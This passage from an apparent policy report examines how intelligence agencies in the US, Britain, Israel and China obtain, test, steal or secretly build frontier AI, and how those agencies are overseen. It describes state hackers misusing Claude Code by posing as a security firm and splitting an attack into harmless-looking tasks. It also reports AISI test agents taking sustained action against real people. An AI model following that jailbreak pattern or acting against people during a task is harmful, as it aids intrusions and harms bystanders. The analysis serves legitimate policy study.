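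But much of the help would give the government knowledge of the company or power over it. A red team that breaks in learns where the defenses are weak. An agency that vets researchers collects personal information about them and may in practice decide who can work on the best models. A company would be in a weaker position to refuse a request from the NSA if the same agency were vetting its staff and guarding its buildings.

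Theft by the NSA is probably not the main danger for an American company, since the agency can ask for access instead. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief in its analysis, but warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

The NSA both spies on foreign targets and helps protect American networks, and these missions can conflict. If the agency were spying through a flaw in a network device that an AI laboratory also used, it might not warn the laboratory, and another state could use the same flaw to reach the weights.

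Government copies of a model are also a risk. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way an attacker can get the weights. A classified network may well be safer than a company's own servers, but the developer cannot check this, and each new copy gives foreign spies another target.

Companies can get some of an intelligence agency's skills without involving the agency, by hiring its former officers. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former officers know how spies work, but they cannot bring current intelligence and must keep their former agency's secrets. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief would approve its secure buildings, whereas the government approves buildings that hold classified material.

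A company that wants the agencies' help could also set conditions. Government testers could attack the system for a fixed period, report every weakness they found and then lose their access. The company could keep control of the encryption keys and apply its two-person rule to government visitors. It could ask the government to warn it about particular applicants but make the hiring decisions itself.

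These conditions would work better for testing than for vetting. A company can verify a weakness that a red team reports by repeating the attack. If the government warns the company about an engineer but says the evidence is classified, the company has to trust the warning or risk hiring a spy.

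## Could a state secretly have more capable AI than the public knows?

A state could probably have AI a few months ahead of anything the public can use, and further ahead on a few secret tasks. Staying years ahead would be much harder. Both judgments are inferences, because an AI capability that a government keeps secret leaves little evidence until someone leaks or admits to it.

### GCHQ's secret invention

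The best precedent is public-key encryption, which Britain's GCHQ invented several years before American academics did. GCHQ's James Ellis wanted an easier way to supply the armed forces with keys. In 1969 a Bell Labs paper from the 1940s gave him an idea, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. In the Bell Labs scheme, the person receiving a telephone call puts noise on the line and then subtracts it, so the caller can speak in secret without a key. In 1970 Ellis wrote a classified paper proving that encryption could work in a similar way.

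Ellis's method needed large tables and was "thoroughly impractical", according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially the RSA cipher. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson developed one very similar to the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976.

Ellis was about six years ahead of the public with the idea, but Cocks was less than four years ahead of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, and Williamson was two years ahead of Diffie and Hellman. GCHQ kept the work secret long after public researchers had caught up. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ published the first of six papers on the work in December 1997, and that Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention.

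To get ahead, GCHQ needed only a few good mathematicians and a problem that hardly anyone outside the agency was working on. The work required no special equipment, so a foreign spy would have had no building or unusual purchase to notice.

GCHQ also got little out of the invention, partly because the computers of the time were slow at the arithmetic, and partly because public-key encryption is most useful to strangers, such as a shopper and a website. An army can send a courier with the keys. GCHQ could not offer the idea to banks or computer companies without revealing it, so outsiders developed it. Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By the mid-1990s GCHQ was pressing the British government to outlaw public-key encryption unless the authorities held everyone's private keys.

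A secret AI model would be more useful than a secret cipher because one agency could use it alone, for example to find flaws in a foreign network. It would also be harder to get, because a frontier model needs thousands of chips, whereas Clifford Cocks devised his cipher at GCHQ without special equipment.

One precedent cannot show how common such leads are. The public knows only about leads that have ended, such as this one and the NSA's early knowledge of the attack that the DES tables resisted.

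### Four routes

A state that wants better AI than the public has could train a model itself, get privileged access to a company's best models, steal a foreign model, or add secret data and tools to an ordinary one. The figures in the table are rough estimates, except for the price of access, which comes from the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies.

| Route | Cost | Staff | Chips | Who might notice |
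|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | About $1 billion for chips and a site, plus research | Hundreds | 20,000 or more | Chip sellers, power companies, satellites, rival employers |
| Privileged access | Up to $100 million a year per company | Dozens | Dozens per copy of the model | The developer's staff |
| Theft | Anything up to a major intelligence operation | A hacking team or one insider | Dozens per copy of the model | The victim, perhaps |
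| Secret data and tools | Mostly salaries | Dozens | About 1,000 for a few days | Almost nobody |

The chip numbers for access and theft are low because a model's weights fit in the memory of a few dozen chips. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them to hold its weights. Four standard servers with eight chips each could therefore run a copy.

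### How large is a secret training run?

A state with 20,000 H100 chips could train a model that needs 10^26 arithmetic operations in about 145 days. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, together they would do 8 × 10^18 a second and finish the training in 12.5 million seconds.

A site with 20,000 H100s would need about 30 megawatts of power. That is a fifth of the roughly 150 megawatts that *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates for 100,000 H100s, including networking and other equipment. The NSA's data center in Utah reportedly has 65 megawatts, more than twice what the site would need.

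Money would not be a serious obstacle to the run itself. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $600 million, and the building, network and power supply might bring the total to $1 billion. Renting the same chips for the run, at $2 to $3 an hour each, would cost between $140 million and $210 million.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders had generally assumed a much higher number. According to a LessWrong post, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

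The secret project would use about one eight-hundredth of the world's AI computing power, which weakens the argument that it would be too big to hide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that computing power equal to 16 million H100s was in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A state could train a good model with far less than the project described in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, which would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and spend about $230 billion a year on hardware. People who think a state project would be impossible to miss may have something of that size in mind.

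However, "most" still allows for the strongest models having used more. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that Anthropic's next big model may need 1.5 × 10^27. These are guesses, but if they are right, a secret project would need much more computing power to match those models.

| Operations | Which model? | Time on 20,000 chips | Chips to finish in 145 days | Power for those chips |
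|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 145 days | 20,000 | 30 megawatts |
| 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 | 14 months | 60,000 | 90 megawatts |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big model | 6 years | 300,000 | 450 megawatts |

A state could therefore match a typical frontier model of 2026 with a fairly small site, but if Nesov is right, getting clearly ahead in 2027 might take a site that is much harder to hide.

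### What the small number leaves out

The figure of 10^26 operations also applies only to a company that already knows how to train the model efficiently. Nesov thinks improvements in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. An agency that lacked them would need about three times as many operations for the same result, which would extend a 145-day run to 14 months. By then the public would probably have a better model.

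Finding such improvements takes experiments, most of which fail. If the experiments needed nine times as much computing as the final run, the whole project would need 10^27 operations. Finishing in a year would then take about 80,000 chips and 120 megawatts, instead of 20,000 chips and 30 megawatts. The nine-to-one ratio is only illustrative, but it shows why research could be harder to hide than the final training run.

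The developers' spending gives some idea of what the research costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $110 million a day, so renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about as much as one or two days of Anthropic's computing. The rest of its computing goes to experiments, other models and serving customers.

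At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone would spend about half as much on computing in a year as the administration requested for the whole national intelligence program for 2026. The last NSA budget request to leak, for 2013, was $10.8 billion. An agency could find $1 billion for one training run, but it would need far more money from Congress to keep up with several companies that each spend tens of billions a year. That increase would be hard to hide from the committees that approve intelligence budgets, although the committees might keep it from the public.

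This comparison overstates the gap somewhat. A secret project has no paying customers to serve, so it can use all its chips for research and its own work. It could also read what companies and universities publish, and perhaps steal their unpublished work.

Staff are probably a bigger obstacle than money. The project would need researchers who have trained large models before, and government pay and clearance rules would make many of them hard to recruit. If 50 well-known researchers left their companies in one year without naming a new employer, colleagues and foreign agencies would wonder where they had gone. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and told Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already publish much less than physicists did in the 1930s,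 so an observer could infer less from silence alone today.

AI could do some of the work of the staff an agency lacks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes models that increasingly automate the work of building their successors. An agency with a copy of such a model on its own network could use it for research without the developer seeing the requests. This would make it easier for a state to train a model on its own, but only if it already had good access to a company's models.

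### Could anyone find the chips?

Several researchers have studied how one state could detect another's hidden data centers, mostly with treaties in mind. They think a site with 20,000 chips is close to the smallest that outsiders could find.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them. The paper estimates that such a site draws about 10 megawatts. The building might cover only 2,000 square meters, but its tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers would stand out. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container.

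The evidence for that limit is thin. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found all the data centers above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below it. They also warn that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

Detection is much less certain if a site is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think it would be difficult to hide a site at the upper end of that range. They also looked at chip sales. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 50 projects of 20,000 chips, though most of the unaccounted-for chips are probably in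 ordinary businesses.

An underwater data center would be hard to see once it was running, but Teague and colleagues think maintaining it would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the 145-day run on 20,000 chips would stop about 1,400 times. Many repairs require a person to clean or reconnect a cable, which is difficult on the seabed. Teague and colleagues consider a mine easier and an ordinary-looking industrial building easier still, because trucks and workers can come and go without attracting attention.

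A site's power use could also reveal it, especially if the site drew 30 megawatts day and night from the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a state might avoid this by generating its own power, since some military ships have reactors that produce over 100 megawatts. According to the paper, spies, leaks and whistleblowers could help reveal secret AI work within a year of a decision to use them, and states already use signals intelligence.

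All this applies mainly to a project that has to hide its building, which the US government would not need to do. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, but the images do not show what the chips are computing. The government could train a model in a known data center on a military base, or in one of the classified clouds it already rents, and hide only the purpose. Foreign agencies with sources inside the project might learn about it well before the American public did.

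### Access to models the public does not have

Companies already have better models than the public can use, so a government that can get access to them doesn't need to train its own. Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had published similar data that included an unreleased OpenAI model from November.

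The charts do not show whether the NSA has used any of these models. But the agency already tests unreleased models, and it had Claude Mythos when only about 40 organizations did. The government versions of Claude also refuse fewer requests than the commercial ones, so an agency can do more with Claude than the public can, even when the underlying model is the same.

This route costs an agency little and needs few chips. The developer hires the researchers, pays for failed experiments and recovers the money from other customers. The agency mainly needs an agreement with the company, a few engineers to adapt the model and enough computers to run it.

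Its weakness is that the company's employees know about it. Axios reported the NSA's use of Mythos 12 days after Anthropic announced the model, but could not establish how the agency was using it. An agency may therefore be able to hide what it can do with a model for longer than it can hide that it has one.

The lead also depends on how long a company waits before releasing a model. If the company normally waits three months, the agency is about three months ahead. Government requests to delay or restrict releases extend the lead, and the government could have the model throughout the delay. A state might hold back a public release to protect its own lead, but no public evidence shows that the US government has done this.

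### Stealing a model

Stealing a model could be the quickest way for a state without a leading AI company to catch up. The state could run the stolen model on a few dozen chips, which would be much harder to find than a training site. AI data centers are already targets. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a reported attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a leading US technology company's data center.

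A state that steals a model gets at most what its developer has, so theft alone cannot put the state ahead of the best developer. Stealing an unreleased model can put it ahead of the public, but that model would be out of date within months unless the state could also steal the next one or knew how to improve it.

The United States has less to gain. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which the NSA can download. It might want an unreleased Chinese model to learn what China can do, but American companies would probably have something at least as capable.

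### Adding secret data and tools

An agency can also start with a publicly available model and add data and tools that nobody else has. The NSA holds intercepted messages, diagrams of foreign networks and its own hacking tools. A model with access to these could be much better at breaking into a particular ministry than a more intelligent model that had no information about the ministry's systems.

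In the simplest version, the agency does no further training and just connects the model to a secret database that it can search for relevant information. It can go further by fine-tuning the model or using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. The agency could use real foreign software for the tasks and its own experts' methods to score the results.

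Data in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, suggest that later training of this kind can make a large difference. Developers first train a model to predict text and measure its errors as the "loss". Kaplan explains that the loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, according to Faisal, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A state could perhaps make similar gains in secret with a model whose weights are public, although OpenAI had expert staff and large amounts of computing for this stage too.

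Smaller improvements need very little computing power. One proposed treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit later training that uses more than 10^23 operations. An agency with 1,000 chips could perform that many operations in about three days, for less than $250,000 at commercial rental prices. A site housing 1,000 chips looks like many other buildings from above.

The result would be narrow, since secret network plans help a model attack those networks but do not make it better at mathematics or biology. No one has published a measurement of how much an agency's data improves a model, so the case for this route rests on reasoning about what the agencies have.

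### Which route is most likely?

The evidence suggests that the United States has privileged access to AI models, probably combined with secret data and tools. Documents and news reports show that US agencies use adapted commercial models and test some models before release. It is an inference that they have combined the best unreleased models with their own secret material, but a fairly safe one for models they have been allowed to keep, because an intelligence agency would want a model for analyzing secret material.

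A secret American model trained from scratch looks less likely, mainly because the government can get most of the benefit without the expense. Recent training runs are small enough, though, that it cannot be ruled out. A state that cannot rely on American companies has more reason to train or steal a model, and could use published weights in the meantime.

A state's secret lead is therefore likely to be months in general ability, and possibly years in a few tasks that depend on secret data. To gain a longer general lead, a state would have to find a major improvement in training methods that no company had found. GCHQ's history shows that a few people can make such a discovery in secret, but GCHQ had very little competition in 1973. A secret AI laboratory would be competing with thousands of researchers who now have AI models to help them.

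## How do British, Israeli and Chinese agencies deal with AI?

Britain has a civilian institute that tests frontier models and publishes many of the results, though it works closely with the intelligence agencies. Israel's signals intelligence unit built its own language model and stored intercepted calls with an American company. Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence agencies, but there is little public evidence of what the agencies get from AI developers.

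| Country | Legal power over companies | Who tests models | What the agencies build or buy | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Surveillance directives, export controls | The NSA, and CAISI on the civilian side | Adapted commercial models | Court records, published orders, leaks |
| Britain | Secret notices that a senior judge must approve | A civilian institute, if developers agree | Commercial cloud services and frontier models | Many test results, very little about notices |
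| Israel | Orders to telecommunications companies, reserve duty for their staff | No known testing before release | An Arabic language model, American cloud services | Leaks and suppliers' statements |
| China | A general duty to assist | The internet regulator, largely for political content | Hacking by contractors, and probably domestic models | Purchasing records, leaks, published weights |

### GCHQ and its public arm

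GCHQ is responsible for signals intelligence and for protecting national security systems, according to ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). The NSA has the same dual mission. Since 2016 GCHQ has done much of its protective work through a branch with its own public identity, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and helps victims of attacks.

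Like the NSA, GCHQ buys from technology companies. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that the agency had bought a cloud service from Amazon to hold secret material for itself and Britain's two other main intelligence agencies. GCHQ now uses frontier AI for translation and intelligence work, and expects AI agents to help defend the country's networks within five years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*.

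The NCSC showed its value to the public in December 2026, when the NSA warned about encryption without explaining why. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, took questions from journalists. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), he said the centre had learned of the discovery behind the warning from its American partner through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He kept the centre's existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems, but said its deadlines "aren't optional". The Prime Minister's office also backed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

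The public now had a second official source, though it was not fully independent. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was valid suggests that British experts had checked it, but he would not name the algorithms. He said that questions about who had found the weakness and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

### The AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on national security and crime. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow, so the government was promoting a company whose models the institute tests.

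Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is roughly what the think tank IFP estimated CAISI would need to do all its work. But AISI has no power to demand a model, and it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reports that even the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, could only urge developers to open their laboratories to testing.

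Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes far more than the NSA does. It has described how well Claude Mythos Preview did in its hacking tests, and it gives away much of its testing software so that other researchers can run similar tests. It also tests Chinese models whose weights are public. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

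The institute is still close to the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. DSIT, the science department that ran AISI at the time, told Parliament in a 2025 letter that AISI worked closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a military research body, and drew on the NCSC's expertise. AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

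The military connection worried the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the connection as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defense and national security. The partnership has a good reason, since judging whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon takes people who understand chemical weapons, but those people also learn what the model could do for their own side.

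In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents it had given internet access for a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. With the NCSC's support, it then tightened its control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October 1 it could resume most of the work. If the NSA has had similar accidents, the public would probably not hear about them, because its tests are classified.

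### Washington's hold on British testing

AISI's access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The stated aim of the request was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A senior US official explained it partly by saying "they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

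The request reportedly also covered the new models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on September 22. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A day later, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He also planned to change a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses would be reported and reviewed (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). That could give Britain some legal power over AI companies, though much less than a right to test models before release would.

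### Secret notices and the Apple case

Britain's strongest known power over technology companies is the technical capability notice, under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. A minister can use one to require a company to be able to help with surveillance, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The authorities still need a separate warrant to read anyone's messages.

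In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Britain had sent Apple such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, saying that it had never built a back door and never would.

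Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for complaints about surveillance. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, wanted to keep secret even the fact that Apple was suing and the broad subject of the case, but the tribunal refused in April.

The dispute became diplomatic because the notice affected Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had sent a new notice in September, this time covering only British users. The narrower scope was apparently a result of American pressure. Apple had not restored the setting in Britain by the end of 2025.

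The law probably covers chatbots, because it applies to services that help people create, manage or store communications, and it counts signals between a person and a thing as communications. If a developer wanted to process chats in sealed hardware so that its own staff could not read them, a minister could perhaps require it to keep a way to access them, and the developer could not tell its users. Since 2024 a minister can also order some companies to give advance warning of changes that would make surveillance harder.

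A Section 702 directive in the United States is mainly a way to get the messages of chosen foreign accounts, while a British notice can affect how a product is built before anyone has chosen an account. Neither is designed to obtain model weights or test an unreleased model.

### Unit 8200's language model

In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian telephone calls and text messages. Analysts would be able to ask the model questions about the people the unit was watching. The outlets' sources said the model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the unit had begun to use it.

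The unit chose to build its own model because commercial models had learned Arabic mostly from written text, and it wanted one that understood how people speak in private. A former intelligence officer who worked on the project said at a 2024 conference that the team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever had. This is the clearest reported example of an agency using secret data to make a model that no company could make.

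It also illustrates the risks. A model trained on a population's private conversations may reveal details about people who were never suspects, or invent them. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that such a model was a guessing machine whose guesses could end up incriminating people. Analysts would catch many errors if they checked each answer against the original call, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

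Israel can order telecommunications companies to help its security services, partly through secret rules. Unit 8200 also has influence through its veterans, many of whom lead technology companies. The unit chooses promising conscripts at about 18, trains them, and releases most of them into the industry a few years later. Its veterans include founders of the security companies Check Point and Wiz. Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in 2025.

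Unit 8200 can also bring people back from technology companies through reserve duty. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, reservists with AI experience from such companies worked on the language model, according to the same reporting. Their employers may never learn what they worked on. The NSA would normally have to hire such experts or sign a contract with their employer.

### Microsoft and the stored calls

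In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been using Microsoft's cloud since 2022 to store recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to leaked Microsoft files, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. The Guardian estimated this was equal to around 200 million hours of audio. One person would need about 23,000 years to listen to it all, so an agency with this much material has an obvious reason to want AI.

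Microsoft said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it opened another review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry but kept its other contracts with the ministry.

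Microsoft had not looked at the stored recordings, because it promises its customers privacy. It relied on its own business records, and Smith acknowledged that the reporting contained information the company could not get by itself. Anthropic would face a similar problem with Claude Gov, since it cannot see what users ask.

The withdrawal may have changed little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon instead. An agency with several possible suppliers can replace one that objects. The episode also helps explain why President Trump demanded in NSPM-11 that no company be able to switch off an AI system US agencies depend on.

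### The Chinese agencies and the duty to assist

China divides this work among two ministries and the military. The Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency that spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. The military has its own signals intelligence and hacking units, most of which have belonged to a new Cyberspace Force since April 2024. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also buys hacking services.

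Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, working for the telecommunications company Huawei, told US regulators in 2018 that the law did not let the state force companies to plant back doors in equipment. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who translates Chinese laws, also thinks many Western readers exaggerate what Article 7 says.

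As Donald Clarke of George Washington University argued in 2019, the law's exact wording hardly matters if no court will stop the state from exceeding it. Yahoo was able to challenge an American directive in court, although it lost. No Chinese company is known to have openly done the same. Other Chinese laws are also more specific. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, requires companies to cooperate when security agencies collect data.

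China already has something like the "first look" that the NSA reportedly wants. Under rules from 2021, a company must report a flaw in its network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies that include part of the Ministry of State Security. The security ministry's hackers may therefore learn about a flaw before the company fixes it. Microsoft has said the rules probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of unknown flaws.

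### What the i-Soon leak revealed

Chinese agencies also buy hacking services from private companies. In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 internal files from one of them, i-Soon, including contracts, product descriptions and staff chats. i-Soon's customers included offices of both security ministries and the military. Its employees complained about low pay, and the company competed with other firms for small contracts.

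American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers in March 2025. They said the company had worked with at least 43 offices of the two ministries and billed about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Sometimes an office chose the target, and at other times i-Soon hacked somebody on its own initiative, then looked for a buyer.

AI could make this market more dangerous. A small contractor with a good model could break into more systems without hiring more experts. It could get the model without a special relationship with the developer, by downloading published weights or opening an account under a false name.

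### State hacking with AI models

State hackers have already used American models this way. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that two groups linked to China had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation, research and fixing code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a much more serious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations and succeeded against a few of them.

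The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. That is a fair complaint, particularly about the claim that a state was responsible.

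Anthropic could discover the attack because the group used Anthropic's own service. If the group had run a model with public weights on its own computers, no developer would have seen the requests. AISI found that such models are only months behind the frontier, so this kind of evidence will probably become less common.

### What is known about Chinese developers

Some evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies help the state. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records from the military and its suppliers. The official did not publish proof of direct help. A purchasing record may only show that a military laboratory wanted computers that could run DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

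Chinese authorities also try to protect what AI developers know. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. American agencies play a similar protective role, although a Chinese researcher would probably find such advice harder to refuse.

China's best-documented tests of AI models check whether they refuse certain questions. Under 2023 rules, companies that offer chatbots to the public generally need a security assessment and must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard required developers to write at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. Many of these questions concern politics. This kind of test provides little evidence of whether a model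 can hack into a power company.

No public document shows whether the Ministry of State Security examines unreleased models, holds copies of private weights or reads users' conversations. It very likely could get any of this access by asking, given Chinese law and the weakness of the courts. But it may never have asked, and the agencies may not want most of what the developers have. Outsiders can at least test the weights that Chinese companies publish, whereas they can test Claude only through Anthropic.

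### Does it help to separate testing from espionage?

AISI's record supports giving civilian testers a leading role, with advice from the agencies. But AISI gets help from GCHQ's public arm, so its record doesn't show that testers can work without the agencies.

Even in a separate building, testers need rules about who receives what they find. Suppose an AISI test reveals an unknown flaw in a popular router. The obvious body to tell is the NCSC, which can warn the manufacturer, but it belongs to GCHQ, which might want to use the flaw. GCHQ's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, published in 2018, starts from the position that disclosure is best. A committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive handles disputed cases. This gives the NCSC a strong influence, although the decision stays inside GCHQ.

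In China, the regulator that tests chatbots is formally separate from the intelligence agencies, but the 2021 rules still give those agencies a route to newly discovered flaws. Giving the NSA a first look at such flaws, with no deadline for disclosing them, would bring the American system closer to China's. A large difference would remain, because American companies could still complain to the press or a court, but they would have less evidence to offer if the government had classified its side of the matter.

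Separate testing would not have addressed Unit 8200's storage of calls, because a tester can measure what a model is able to do but not how an agency uses it after buying it. In that case the checks came from leaks, journalists and a supplier that was embarrassed into looking again.

A civilian tester also needs some independence from politicians. AISI lost access to American models for several weeks because the White House asked the developers to withhold them. CAISI does not depend on a foreign government for access, but officials in its own government reportedly told it to stop publishing.

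## Who oversees the agencies' use of AI, and what escapes them?

Congress, a secret court, inspectors general and a privacy board oversee the NSA. They see much of how the agency collects communications, and have occasionally halted collection. They have less control over its AI work. No court approves an informal request to an AI company, and the privacy board has had only one member since early 2025.

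### How the Church Committee changed oversight

Until the 1970s, a few senior members of Congress heard about intelligence work informally, and some preferred not to know much. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on American antiwar activists. The Senate set up the Church Committee the next month.

Besides SHAMROCK, the committee exposed an NSA watch list, later codenamed MINARET, that held about 1,650 American names between 1967 and 1973. The NSA searched intercepted messages for these names without warrants and sent what it found to agencies such as the FBI. An NSA history declassified in 2013 shows that the list included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Frank Church himself.

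The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up the surveillance court. Under this system, the agencies may keep secrets from the public but must share many of them with a few outsiders. Its designers were thinking mainly about wiretaps, where there is usually a target, a company and an order to inspect.

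### The intelligence committees

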